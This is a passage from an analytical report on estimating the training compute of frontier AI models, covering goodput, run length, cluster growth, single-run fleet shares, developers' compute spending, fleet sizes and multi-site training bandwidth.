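Llama 3's 34.5% already accounts for interruptions, so multiplying it by a goodput of 90% to get 31% would count them twice. DeepSeek-V3's 34.6% may be an exception to the last row and need a deduction, because its chip-hours may leave out interruptions.

"Goodput" can also have a broader meaning. Google's *Machine Learning Fleet Efficiency* (2025) defines "ML Productivity Goodput" as the product of three fractions: the share of time a job has all the chips it needs, the share of that time that produces saved progress, and the program's speed relative to its ideal speed. The last is similar to MFU, so multiplying the combined figure by MFU would count poor utilization twice.

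Slow hardware is easier to overlook than failed hardware. *MCCL* (2026) cites evidence that slowdowns from network congestion last 72 minutes on average. Training continues during them, so they lower average MFU but not goodput. An estimator who combines a benchmark's MFU with measured goodput will therefore miss these slowdowns.

### A range for goodput

For a 2026 or 2027 run on 100,000 chips or more, a reasonable range for the share of run time spent on productive training is 70% to 95%, with 85% as the central value. The low end is close to what Meta calculated using the pauses it measured, and the high end would require developers to match the best results from smaller clusters. A mature system with up to about 30,000 chips should reach 90% to 97%.

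Goodput could be lower than 70% at 370,000 chips if each failure stopped the run for several minutes. But a developer facing such losses would have good reason to improve the software first or use fewer chips. Goodput adds little to the total uncertainty. If its errors are independent of those in utilization, including it raises the combined high-to-low ratio only from 2.9 to 3.0.

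## Setting the length of the run

A developer can end a training run whenever it judges the model good enough or the release urgent enough, so the hardware doesn't determine how long the run lasts.

### How long runs have lasted

Epoch AI fitted a trend to the training times of 38 language models released since 2020, each among the five largest by training compute when it came out. Training time grew by a factor of 1.4 per year (90% interval: 1.3 to 1.5).

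Longer runs explain about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. To calculate this share, Epoch AI divides the logarithm of each factor's annual growth by the sum of the logarithms. With the first section's growth rates for training time, number of chips and chip speed, the share is:

ln 1.53 ÷ (ln 1.53 + ln 1.69 + ln 1.41) ≈ 0.33

Training time grows faster here than in the 38-model sample because the two analyses use different models and starting years. Multiplying the three factors gives growth of about 3.6x per year. If runs stopped getting longer and the other two trends continued, growth would slow to 2.4x per year.

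For 2025 and 2026, the developers that disclose enough to calculate the length of a training run are mostly smaller ones or those that publish their models. *Llama 3* and *DeepSeek-V3* are included for comparison.

| Model | Chips | Stage | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 405B (2024) | up to 16,384 H100s | Mostly pretraining | 78 to 90 days |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 2,048 H800s | Pretraining | 54 days |
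| Apertus 70B (2025) | 4,096 Grace Hoppers | Pretraining | about 90 days |
| Trinity Large (2026) | 2,048 B300s | Pretraining | 33 days |
| MAI-Base-1 (2026) | 8,192 GB200s | Main pretraining | about 21 days |
| Beam (2026) | 6,144 GB300s | Main pretraining | 22 days |
| Beam (2026) | about 10,500 GB300s | Reinforcement learning | about 4 weeks |

Several of these run lengths are chip-hours divided by the number of chips, which can underestimate the actual time. *Apertus* (2025), the report on a Swiss open model, puts the main run at about 6 million GPU-hours, or 61 days on 4,096 chips. That total excludes failures, downtime and early performance problems. With overheads included, the report's realistic estimate is 90 days.

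The run length for MAI-Base-1, a Microsoft model, is also an inference. Lockwood, in *MAI-1*, derives 510 hours from Microsoft's statements that goodput was 90% and overhead was 51 hours. The counting formula supports this. Microsoft trained 35 billion active parameters on 30 trillion tokens (Microsoft AI, 2026), which takes 6.3e24 FLOP. Doing that in 459 productive hours on 8,192 chips requires 19% of the BF16 peak, close to the MFU of about 20% that Microsoft reports. Training on a further 3.4 trillion tokens of longer texts would have added at least two days.

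The three 2026 models had much shorter pretraining than the trend suggests. Epoch AI expects the trend to reach 8.6 months in May 2027, which implies about 7.5 months for a frontier model released in December 2026. But MAI-Base-1 used less than a third of GPT-4's estimated compute, so runs of this size are weak evidence of how long the largest ones last.

A developer may use faster chips to shorten a run. Arcee, a company of about 30 people, pretrained Trinity Large on a cluster that the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes as brand new. Its chief technology officer, Lucas Atkins, says in VentureBeat's *Arcee's U.S.-made open source Trinity Large and 10T checkpoint offer rare look* that pretraining would probably have taken two or three months on the previous generation of chips, and that the field would have moved on to newer models. Arcee used the extra speed to finish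 sooner, so its training compute was no larger than it would have been on the older chips.

### Why a fixed deadline has a best length

In *The longest training run*, Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022) asked when a developer with a fixed budget and deadline should start training. Starting earlier leaves more time for training, but starting later lets the developer buy better chips and use better algorithms.

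Suppose chips and algorithms together improve at a continuous rate *g* per year. A developer that starts *L* years before the deadline has to use chips and methods that are worse by a factor of e^(−*gL*) than those available at the deadline. Effective compute, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra operations, is then:

**effective compute ∝ *L* × e^(−*gL*)**

The derivative with respect to *L* is e^(−*gL*) × (1 − *gL*). It is positive for short runs, negative for long ones and zero at:

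**best length = 1 ÷ *g***

The rate *g* is the natural logarithm of the yearly improvement factor. If combined progress is 2.3 times per year, *g* is 0.83 and the best length is a little over 14 months. At 3.8 times per year, *g* is 1.34 and the best length is 9 months.

| Source of the rate | Chips, per year | Algorithms, per year | Combined | Best length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sevilla and colleagues | 1.32 | 1.72 | 2.3 | 14.6 months |
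| Epoch AI, revised | 1.35 | 3 | 4.05 | 8.6 months |
| Cost of training GPT-2 | not separated | not separated | 2.5 | 13 months |

Almost all of the difference between the first two rows comes from algorithms. Sevilla and colleagues used a 44-fold improvement over seven years, measured mainly on image-recognition models, and warned that it was probably too low for language models. The revised rate of 3 has a range of 2 to 6, so the best length could be from 6.1 to 14.2 months. The date when actual runs reach that length is even less certain, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029.

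The last row comes from a post by the researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2026). Karpathy matched GPT-2, a small model from 2019, for about $73, down from $43,000. The cost fell 600-fold in seven years, or 2.5 times per year. Both cheaper hardware and better methods contributed, but progress on a small, old model may differ from progress at the frontier.

Missing the best length costs little. The table assumes a best length of 8.6 months.

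| Run length | Effective compute, compared with the best length |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 67% |
| 4.3 months | 82% |
| 6 months | 94% |
| 8.6 months | 100% |
| 12 months | 94% |

Run length affects the number of operations much more than it affects effective compute. A developer that waits and trains for 4.3 months instead of 8.6 has half the time and chips that are about 11% better for the money, so it performs 44% fewer operations. Its effective compute is only 18% lower because its algorithms are newer. The derivation therefore can't narrow an estimate in FLOP much, even if developers follow it fairly closely.

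### What the derivation leaves out

Budgets for AI training have been growing, which gives developers another reason to wait. Using their 2022 rates, Sevilla and colleagues found that growing budgets cut the best run length from 14.6 to 6.5 months if the developer has to buy all its chips at the start.

Epoch AI leaves budgets out of its revised estimate, reasoning that developers can add new chips during a run. This is exactly right if only hardware improves, because the developer can spend new money when it arrives and gains nothing by delaying the start. But a case added to Sevilla and colleagues' article in May 2026 also includes progress in algorithms, and assumes the developer fixes its algorithms at the start. Chips added later then have to use the older algorithms, and the best length is 10.2 months. With Epoch AI's revised rates and the budget growth from the 2022 article, the same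 equation gives about 6.6 months.

But developers may not have to fix their algorithms at the start. As a reader of *The longest training run* pointed out, they save checkpoints anyway and can resume from them with improved methods. Microsoft did something similar in reinforcement learning when it had a better base model. It trained the new model on responses generated by its predecessor and continued from there. This weakens the reason to wait, because starting early no longer commits the developer to old methods.

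*Empirical evidence against the longest training run*, a student project from a 2023 mentorship program with Epoch AI, raised other objections. New chips arrive every one or two years, so delaying a run by a few months often gives no access to better hardware. Epoch AI doesn't think that allowing for this would change its conclusions much. The derivation also charges the full price of the chips to one run, but the developer can reuse them afterwards, so a short run on many chips costs less than the derivation implies. Sevilla and colleagues accept that their result doesn't apply to developers that rent a small part of a cloud provider's capacity.

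The project also tested the theory on 95 past runs. The longest had lasted six months, which exceeded only the tightest version of the limit, 5.4 months. But the chips averaged 2.5 years old, and researchers who replied to questions said they didn't plan around hardware progress. Developers seem to have stayed below the limit for other reasons.

The most likely reason is competition. An Epoch AI researcher who commented on the project wrote that developers mostly weigh the improvement from further training against the attention and market share they lose by releasing later. The researcher still expected a limit of about a year to hold as long as hardware and algorithms keep improving at recent rates. An estimator can use 9 to 12 months as a soft ceiling on the time from fixing a training recipe to finishing the model, but this range doesn't predict how long a given run will last.

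### Clusters that grow during the run

If the number of chips changes, chips × length no longer gives the right total. The estimator has to divide the run into periods and add them up:

**training compute = sum over periods of (chips × peak speed × single-run share × period length × MFU × goodput)**

Suppose a developer starts a 180-day run on 100,000 GB200s and doubles the number of chips every 60 days.

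| Days | Chips in the run | Chip-days |
|---|---|---|
| 1–60 | 100,000 | 6 million |
| 61–120 | 200,000 | 12 million |
| 121–180 | 400,000 | 24 million |
| Total | | 42 million |

With the BF16 peak of 2.5e15 FLOP/s, an MFU of 20% and a goodput of 85%, the total is:

42e6 chip-days × 86,400 seconds × 2.5e15 FLOP/s × 0.20 × 0.85 ≈ 1.5e27 FLOP

Using the starting number of chips for all 180 days would give 6.6e26 FLOP, and using the final number would give 2.6e27. The last third of the run contributes 57% of the compute, so the run's end date matters more than its start date. Ending the run 30 days later would make it 17% longer but add 29% to the compute.

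When a cluster grows steadily and no dates are available for each phase, the sum becomes an integral. If capacity grows at a continuous rate *r*, the average over a run is:

average capacity = starting capacity × (e^(*rL*) − 1) ÷ (*rL*)

Epoch AI found that the largest single site grew by a factor of 3.3 per year. At that rate, the average capacity over six months is 1.37 times the starting capacity, or 75% of the final capacity.

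These calculations apply only to chips that join the run. Epoch AI believes developers can add chips partway through, but that doing so takes engineering effort. Changing the hardware can also slow training. Members of EleutherAI, an open research group, told the student project that GPT-4's training took longer because OpenAI switched hardware midway. The number of chips can also fall during a run. Microsoft used 8,192 chips for most of MAI-Base-1's training but only 4,096 for the last 150 billion tokens, which were in very long texts.

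### When a run starts and ends

Company announcements and news reports may describe a whole project as if it were one run. Trinity Large's pretraining took 33 days, but it was part of a program that, according to Lockwood, produced four models in six months. Multiplying the full cluster's capacity by six months would overstate Trinity Large's pretraining compute by a factor of more than five. The correct length for the calculation is the time the chips spent training the model, excluding preparation and any gaps between stages.

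The start is usually clear for pretraining, but reinforcement learning can begin before the final base model exists. The reinforcement learning behind Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1 continued across several base models. Microsoft also trained three specialist models, one for science and competitive programming, one for software engineering, and one for helpfulness and safety. It then used their responses to train a single model, which went through a final, lighter round of reinforcement learning. Counting only the training of the released model's own weights would leave out most of this work, while counting everything that shaped the model would include work on base models that Microsoft later replaced. Under the European Commission's guidelines, at least the computation that generated the retained responses would probably count as producing synthetic data.

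The end of a run can be just as unclear, because a developer may release a model and continue training it. In Dean's scenario, a model called Agent-2 finishes in March 2027 with 2e28 FLOP. Its developer then does no more large pretraining runs and instead adds 1e28 FLOP of further training by August and another 1e28 by December. The total for this line of models is therefore 2e28 FLOP in March and 4e28 by December.

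A workable convention is to count from the start of the base model's pretraining to the end of training for the released version. Later versions built on the same base then get a dated cumulative total. Specialist models and earlier base models can have separate entries if there is enough information to estimate their compute.

### The lengths forecasters assume

Forecasters who count only pretraining often assume three or four months. Those who count all training assume much longer.

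| Forecast | Length | Activity |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Nishball, 100,000 H100s | 100 days | One run on the whole cluster |
| Dean, OpenAI run in 2024 | 4 months | Pretraining |
| Dean, Agent-1 | July 2025 to February 2026 | Pretraining and post-training |
| Dean, Agent-2 | April 2026 to March 2027 | Pretraining and post-training |

Sometimes a source only implies the length of the run. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Epoch AI's Josh You estimates that a run of 1e27 FLOP would take at least 200,000 GPUs. If these are H100s at 40% of their BF16 peak, a run on 200,000 of them would last 146 days.

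Dean's year of training for Agent-2 is closer to the usual three or four months than it looks, because only part of it is pretraining. In Dean's forecast, pretraining takes 40% of training compute in 2026 and 10% in early 2027. If every month had the same compute, that would amount to about four months of pretraining. Assuming that a pretraining cluster runs for the full year at pretraining's utilization would overstate Agent-2's pretraining compute by a factor of about three. The run length, chip count, utilization and single-run share therefore all have to describe the same activity.

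The ranges below are judgments for a frontier run in 2026 or 2027, meant to cover about 80% of the possibilities.

| Part of the run | Range | Central value | High ÷ low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 60–150 days | 95 days | 2.5 |
| Whole run, including reinforcement learning | 90–270 days | 150 days | 3.0 |

The pretraining range starts well above the three to five weeks of the disclosed 2026 runs because those models were much smaller. It ends near the top of Epoch AI's range for GPT-4.5. For the whole run, the low end allows two months of pretraining and one month of reinforcement learning, about as long as Beam's. The high end is close to the revised best length. The central value of 150 days is shorter than the trend's 7.5 months because a developer that finishes early loses little effective compute and gets its model to market sooner.

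## Estimating the share of compute given to one run

The remaining factor in the formula is the single-run share, the fraction of the available chips used for one training run while it lasts. Developers rarely publish it, so outsiders infer it from company accounts, estimates of company fleets and a few runs with known chip counts. These sources measure different fractions, and confusing one fraction with another can change an estimate by a factor of four or more.

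### Site share, fleet share and annual share

| Share | Definition |
|---|---|
| Site share | Chips in the run ÷ chips working at one site |
| Fleet share | Chips in the run ÷ all the chips the company uses while the run lasts |
| Annual share | Chip-time or money the run consumes ÷ chip-time or money the company uses in a year |

An estimate that starts from the chips at one site needs the site share, and one that starts from a whole company's chips needs the fleet share. The annual share doesn't belong in the formula, because it already reflects how long the run lasted. Multiplying a company's chips by the annual share and then by a three-month run length would count the length twice and give a quarter of the right answer.

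The site and fleet shares can differ widely, as they did for Llama 4 Behemoth. Meta trained it on 32,000 H100s, and Epoch AI notes that the company had built a cluster of 100,000 H100s for frontier models in late 2024. If the run took place there, its site share was 32%. Meta's frontier AI group had about 248,000 H100e at the end of 2024, which gives a fleet share of 13%. The share falls to 6% if the fleet includes all 562,000 H100e that Meta had in operation, some of which were used to select posts and ads for its social networks.

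For a fleet of constant size, the conversion from fleet share to annual share is:

**annual share = fleet share × run length in days ÷ 365**

A run that uses 30% of the fleet for three months uses 7.5% of the year's compute. Companies often report research and development (R&D) separately from inference (serving users). R&D covers experiments, synthetic data generation and all training, including final runs. A run's share of R&D compute is its share of the year's total compute divided by the fraction of that total that goes to R&D. If half the year's compute goes to R&D and the rest to inference, the run in this example uses 15% of the year's R&D compute.

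When a fleet is growing, a run's share of the year's compute can't be converted into a share of the fleet without knowing roughly when the run took place. If a fleet quadruples over a year at a constant percentage rate, a run that uses 30% of it from January to March takes 4.1% of the year's compute, while one that uses 30% from October to December takes 11.7%.

### What companies spend on final runs

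Most of the direct evidence is about spending. For OpenAI in 2024, Epoch AI started from press reports of the company's cloud bill, which listed $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research compute. OpenAI had spread the research cost over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two, which put the actual research cost in 2024 at $2 billion and total R&D compute spending at $5 billion. It then estimated the cost of the final training runs for models that OpenAI released or announced from the second quarter of 2024 to the first quarter of 2025, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and the video model Sora Turbo. These runs cost about $480 million, or 9.6% of R&D compute spending. If OpenAI had spread the research cost over three years, the share would be 8%. The spending figures come from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so they include a projection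 for the last quarter.

One company's figures for one year might be unusual. In their March 2026 analysis, Denain and Wu added two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had disclosed their R&D compute spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange.

| Company | Spending period | Releases counted | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | Q2 2024 to Q1 2025 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
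| MiniMax | Q4 2024 to Q3 2025 | 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | Q3 2024 to Q2 2025 | Q4 2024 to Q3 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The releases start one quarter after the spending because companies pay for a model's development several months before they release it. When spending is growing fast, comparing releases with spending in the same months would make the share look smaller.

Neither Chinese company published what its final runs cost. Denain and Wu estimated the cost by dividing each model's estimated training compute by the speed a chip achieves in practice to get chip-hours, then multiplying by a rental price. They repeated the calculation 50,000 times with randomly drawn inputs. For the price, the 10th and 90th percentiles were $1.50 and $3.00 per chip-hour. Each repetition used the same utilization rates and price for all models, because Denain and Wu judged that these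 depend mostly on the market and the period. This keeps the uncertainty realistically wide, since independent errors would partly cancel when summed over many models.

MiniMax's share depends heavily on Hailuo 02, a video model whose training cost has a 90% interval of $5 million to $51 million. Leaving out the Hailuo family lowers the share from 22.6% to 12.2%, with a 90% interval of 6.4% to 23.5%. But 12.2% is too low, because the R&D total still includes research on Hailuo. Z.ai's 12.3% may be too high, because its reported spending covers fees to outside providers but not the hardware it owns.

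All three percentages include every model released in the period, so the largest single run took a smaller share. They are also shares of spending, not of FLOP. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs, as Denain and Wu point out, so final runs probably account for a larger share of the operations than of the spending. If final runs had twice the utilization of experiments, 9.6% of the spending would buy 17.5% of the operations. Spending is still the more useful measure for the formula used here, because when all chip-hours cost the same, a share of spending is also a share of chip-time, and the formula accounts for utilization separately.

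### From OpenAI's spending to a fleet share

A run with a small annual share can have a large fleet share. GPT-4.5 accounted for most of the $480 million. The geometric midpoints of Epoch AI's ranges for the run are 63,000 H100s and 122 days, and it probably lasted from May to September 2024. OpenAI's fleet grew from about 103,000 H100e at the end of 2023 to about 386,000 a year later. If it grew steadily, it had about 210,000 H100e in mid-July, which gives GPT-4.5 a fleet share of about 30%. Epoch AI's full range of 40,000 to 100,000 chips gives a share of 19% to 48%.

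The run used about 10% of the year's total chip-time. Since R&D made up 74% of OpenAI's compute spending, this is about 13% of R&D compute. At $2.12 per chip-hour, the midpoint of the price range, the run cost about $390 million, or only 8% of R&D compute spending. The two shares differ because OpenAI's $6.8 billion bill, divided by the fleet's hours, comes to about $3.60 per H100e-hour, well above the price Epoch AI assumed for the run. Either the fleet was larger than estimated or the bill included more than chips. If the run's chips cost as much per hour as the rest, the 9.6% estimate for all of OpenAI's final runs is too low.

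The share then seems to have fallen. Epoch AI judges that GPT-5's final run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, while OpenAI's R&D compute spending rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. Even if GPT-5's run cost as much as GPT-4.5's, it would have been only about 4% of the 2025 figure. A forecaster who scaled GPT-4.5's compute in proportion to OpenAI's budget would have predicted an increase instead of a decrease.

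### How large the fleets are

The fleet share is useful only with an estimate of the fleet. The table gives median estimates from Epoch AI's data on AI chip users, with 90% intervals for 2025.

| Developer | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | 90% interval, 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.39 million H100e | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 4.5x |
| Google DeepMind | 0.42 million | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 3.8x |
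| Anthropic | 0.21 million | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 5.7x |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 0.25 million | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 4.0x |
| SpaceXAI | 0.20 million | 0.64 million | 0.59–0.79 million | 3.1x |

The estimate for OpenAI rests on the company's own disclosure of its power capacity. The estimate for Anthropic rests mainly on a memo that OpenAI wrote for investors, which put Anthropic at 1.4 GW at the end of 2025. That is about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity, although Anthropic's cloud bill for the year was only 42% of OpenAI's. Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year, and many of its chips are relatively cheap, which could explain the difference.

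Google and Meta own far more chips than their AI laboratories use. Google had about 3.4 million H100e in operation at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI assigns 46% of this to DeepMind. Google has said that about half its machine-learning compute serves its cloud business, but DeepMind's share of each half is largely guesswork. The 90% interval for DeepMind's overall share is 32% to 67%, and for Meta's laboratory it is 33% to 81%. The choice of fleet matters more than this uncertainty, because applying the share of DeepMind's chips given to one run to all 5 million H100e that Google owned would overstate the run's compute by a factor of about three.

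Epoch AI hasn't published equivalent estimates for the end of 2026, but there are strong hints in spending and power forecasts. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple its 2025 spending. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), some third parties expect OpenAI and Anthropic each to have 5 to 6 GW by the end of the year. Because newer chips do more per watt, this suggests computing capacity will roughly quadruple. A three- to fourfold increase would give OpenAI 5 to 7 million H100e.

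Anthropic's spending has grown even faster. Its compute and infrastructure expense rose from $2.3 billion in the first half of 2025 to $8.9 billion in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026) reports that $5.6 billion of the 2026 amount fell in the second quarter, which leaves $3.3 billion for the first. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* page puts the third quarter at nearly $10 billion.

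A tripling of spending in two quarters doesn't mean that the fleet tripled, because chip rental prices vary widely. Anthropic had 1.19 million H100e at the start of the year, so it paid at most about $1.30 per H100e-hour in the first quarter. Since then it has rented chips from SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month. Google's contract with SpaceX, at $920 million a month for about 280,000 H100e, comes to $4.50 per H100e-hour. If Anthropic pays SpaceX a similar price and still pays its other suppliers the first-quarter price, its third-quarter spending would cover about 2.5 million H100e. If it paid the first-quarter price for all its chips, the same spending would cover 3.5 million.

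OpenAI forecasts "low double-digit" gigawatts for 2027, but an estimator shouldn't assume that laboratories can keep quadrupling their computing capacity each year, because the world's total only about triples. If two companies that together had 20% of the total kept quadrupling their capacity, their share would grow by a third each year and reach about 80% within five years.

### Research and inference

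The split between R&D and inference sets an upper limit on the fleet share, unless a company is willing to divert chips from serving customers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) describes OpenAI's split in 2025 as roughly even. For Anthropic in 2025, Epoch AI estimated inference spending at $2.7 billion from reports of the company's revenue and gross margin, and counted the $4.1 billion Anthropic reportedly spent on training models as R&D compute. Citing Anthropic's prospectus, Downing's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports that less than a third of the company's compute bill in the first half of 2026 went to serving customers.

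| Company and period | Compute spending | Part for R&D |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $6.8 billion | 74% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $16.3 billion | about half |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $6.8 billion | 60% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $8.9 billion | more than half |

The two companies' splits seem to be moving in different directions, so one company's split is a poor guide to the other's. A run that takes 20% of the fleet would use 40% of the R&D chips at OpenAI's 2025 split but only 27% at its 2024 split.

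Some inference capacity is also unavailable for training. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Anthropic's models through their own cloud services. Anthropic pays for the chips these services use to run its models, about 10% of its total in 2025, but may not be able to reassign them to research. OpenAI's fleet estimate probably leaves out the chips Microsoft uses in the same way, which could increase the estimate by up to a quarter. An estimator shouldn't count these chips as available for a training run.

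### What raises and lowers the share

A developer can use a large share of its fleet for one run more easily when its capacity is concentrated on one campus. At the end of 2025, Amazon's New Carlisle site had about 470,000 H100e, probably all or nearly all for Anthropic. A run that used the whole site would have used 39% of Anthropic's fleet. SpaceXAI had 44% of its fleet in the first phase of Colossus 2. OpenAI's chips were more spread out.

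A developer also has more reason to concentrate its chips on one run if it expects a larger run to produce a much better model. With GPT-5, OpenAI seems to have found that extra post-training was a better use of compute than a larger base model. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI could have scaled up further, but was unwilling to take the extra time because of competition. Epoch AI expected OpenAI's next flagship to use more training compute than GPT-4.5 once OpenAI had learned how to scale post-training productively.

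Companies behind the frontier might use a larger share of their compute for final runs because they can copy what works instead of running experiments to find out. MiniMax's 22.6% fits this idea, and Anthropic has accused the company of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to train its own models. But Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's, and Denain and Wu don't think three companies are enough to tell whether the idea is right.

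Training competes with serving customers for the same chips. In a commentary summarized in Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla estimate that the number of tokens the world's chips can serve is growing by a factor of three to four per year, while demand is growing by a factor of about ten. If that continued, companies would have to raise prices, turn customers away or use research chips to serve them. Anthropic's accounts suggest that customer demand hadn't displaced research by mid-2026, even though the company earned about two dollars in revenue for each dollar it spent on compute.

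Having several types of chip also limits the share of compute that one run can use. Chips in a standard run wait for the slowest, so a developer would normally give each run a single type. Anthropic uses Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs, and GPUs from Nvidia and AMD, and has built software to assign work among them. Trainium2 chips made up about half of its power capacity at the end of 2025, so a pretraining run confined to them couldn't have used much more than half of the fleet.

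### Capacity rented to competitors

The company that owns a site isn't always the one that trains there. SpaceX's two Colossus sites had about 1.4 million H100e in mid-2026, but in May SpaceX agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, about 280,000 H100e, and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic. This left at most 1.1 million H100e for its own laboratory, SpaceXAI. SpaceX's contract with Google for 110,000 GPUs began in October, and it has a smaller one with Reflection, worth $150 million a month.

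Colossus 2 now has about 1.48 million H100e. Google's chips are presumably there, since Anthropic has all of Colossus 1. Subtracting those, and about 46,000 H100e for Reflection if it pays the same price as Google, leaves 1.15 million for SpaceXAI and Anthropic together. Anthropic's share of that isn't public. The May agreement would cost Anthropic about $55 billion by the end of 2029, but Forlini reports that its deals with SpaceX between May and October were worth up to $120.5 billion by the same date. The later deals must therefore cover much more capacity, though SpaceX may not have built all of it yet. Assigning all of Colossus 2 to a SpaceXAI run overstates the available chips by a factor of at least 1.3.

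Renting moves capacity between companies without changing the total, so an estimator who subtracts rented chips from the owner should add them to the tenant. But the tenant's access to them may be less secure. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which supply much of its compute and compete with it, could "prioritize their own compute needs". Anthropic has begun leasing its own data centers, partly to reduce this risk.

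### Training across several sites

By the end of 2026, even a very large campus will hold only a minority of a leading company's chips. Stargate Abilene, with 1.02 million H100e, would be 15% to 20% of an OpenAI fleet of 5 to 7 million H100e. A training run that uses a larger share of the fleet has to span several sites.

The simplest way to divide a run between sites is data parallelism. Each site holds a full copy of the model and processes part of every batch of text. The sites then exchange their gradients, the numbers that show how each parameter should change, and all make the same update. If they are connected in a ring, each link carries about one full set of gradients per update in each direction, usually with 16 bits per parameter. The links therefore need a bandwidth of:

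**bandwidth = parameters × 16 bits ÷ (time allowed for the exchange − signal delay)**

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a hypothetical training run on 10 GW of facility power. The data centers would sit next to 23 gas power plants in the eastern half of the United States, each with 300 to 800 MW of spare capacity, and 4,800 km of optical fiber would connect them. The model would have 72 trillion parameters, 4 trillion of them active, and would train on 2,000 trillion tokens.

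The time available for each exchange depends on the batch size. With 1.1 billion tokens per batch, the run needs about 1.8 million updates, and finishing in 100 days allows 4.8 seconds for each. Epoch AI wanted the exchange to add no more than 5% to this, or 240 milliseconds. Light takes about 24 milliseconds to travel through 4,800 km of fiber, which leaves 216 milliseconds to send the data:

72e12 parameters × 16 bits ÷ 0.216 seconds ≈ 5.3e15 bits per second

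Epoch AI rounds this up to 6 petabits (6e15 bits) per second, 30 times the capacity of the transatlantic cable MAREA. It would take about 120 fiber pairs. The fiber and switches would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the $90 billion needed to build the data centers, and the computers inside would cost another $150 billion or more. So bandwidth on this scale is unusual but affordable. A model of today's size, with 2 trillion parameters and 20 seconds per update, would need only about 33 terabits (3.3e13 bits) per second on the same network, a sixth of MAREA's capacity.

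The total training compute of 5e28 FLOP in this scenario is optimistic because it assumes that 3.7 million GB200-generation chips reach 30% of their FP8 peak. That is twice the central value for pretraining given earlier, so half that total is more likely. The calculation also makes no separate allowance for failures. At Llama 3's failure rate per chip, a run on 3.7 million chips would be interrupted every 49 seconds. Only a system that continues training without the failed machines could make progress at that rate.

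The batch size is another weak point. If batches are too large, the extra text in each one adds little to what the model learns. Epoch AI extrapolated its batch size of 1.1 billion tokens from published experiments, and that is 17 times the largest batch DeepSeek used for DeepSeek-V3. If the largest useful batch were half that size, each update would have to take half as long, and the links would need about 12 petabits per second to stay within the 5% allowance.

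Epoch AI also assumes in its scenario that coordination within each site is solved, and it doubts that these power plants could offer so much capacity. Links between sites add points of failure, and a company would need permits in many states. For these reasons, Epoch AI expects companies to build the largest single campuses they can and to spread training over distant sites only when they can't get enough power in one place, probably at around 10 GW.

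Developers have already split training between buildings on a smaller scale. Google trained Gemini 2.5 across several nearby buildings, and Nvidia tested the method on a 340-billion-parameter model, using two data centers 1,000 km apart. Microsoft plans a network to link AI data centers in different regions for the same purpose. A developer with several buildings in one region may therefore not be limited to the chips in one of them, though none of these examples is a frontier run spread over a continent.

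Reinforcement learning is easier to divide between sites. The chips that generate text don't need to exchange gradients, only to receive new versions of the model and send back their responses. A developer could in principle keep the training chips on one campus and place the others elsewhere. Since 80% or more of the chips in Beam's reinforcement learning were generating text, the whole run could then use several times as many chips as the campus holds, and a single site's capacity would be a poor guide to the run's compute.

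### Shares for a 2026 or 2027 run

The ranges below are judgments for the largest run at a leading developer, meant to cover about 80% of the possibilities.

| Starting point | Range | Central value | High ÷ low |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large site built for training | 30–95% | 60% | 3.2 |
| The developer's whole fleet | 10–40% | 20% | 4.0 |

For a site, the low end is close to Behemoth's probable share, and the high end leaves a few percent of the chips as spares. The range applies to the capacity left after subtracting what is rented to other companies. For a fleet, the low end is a little below Behemoth's 13%, and the high end is between the middle and the top of the range for GPT-4.5. The central value is below GPT-4.5's 30% because fleets have grown faster than the largest sites since 2024 and most developers now serve many more customers.

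The spending data offer a rough check on the central value of 20%. A run that takes 20% of a constant fleet for 150 days uses 8% of the year's compute, or 16% of R&D compute if R&D takes half of the total. That is between Z.ai's 12.3% and MiniMax's 22.6% but above OpenAI's 9.6%, and each of those shares covers several models. The central value may therefore be somewhat high for a company that experiments as much as OpenAI. Dean's 20% isn't directly comparable because it is the share of total compute used by all of a leading company's training runs, not the share one run takes while it lasts.

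The fleet share has a wider range than utilization or run length. A run with a high fleet share, like one with a high chip count, is also less likely to be long. A 270-day run on 40% of the fleet would use 30% of a year's compute, or 59% of R&D compute if R&D gets half the total. That is a far larger share than any of the three companies spent on all its final runs together.

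## A worked estimate for a one-gigawatt data center

Suppose a company announces a campus with 1 GW of facility power, fills it with GB200 chips and finishes it before starting a large training run there. The company hasn't said how long the run will last or how many of the chips it will use. An outsider can still estimate the run's compute by choosing a value for each factor in the formula.

The first steps depend only on the hardware. Since the example doesn't specify the operator, it uses a peak PUE of 1.3, halfway between Epoch AI's defaults for hyperscalers and for other companies:

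1,000 MW ÷ 1.3 ≈ 769 MW of IT power

769 MW ÷ 2,090 W per chip ≈ 368,000 chips

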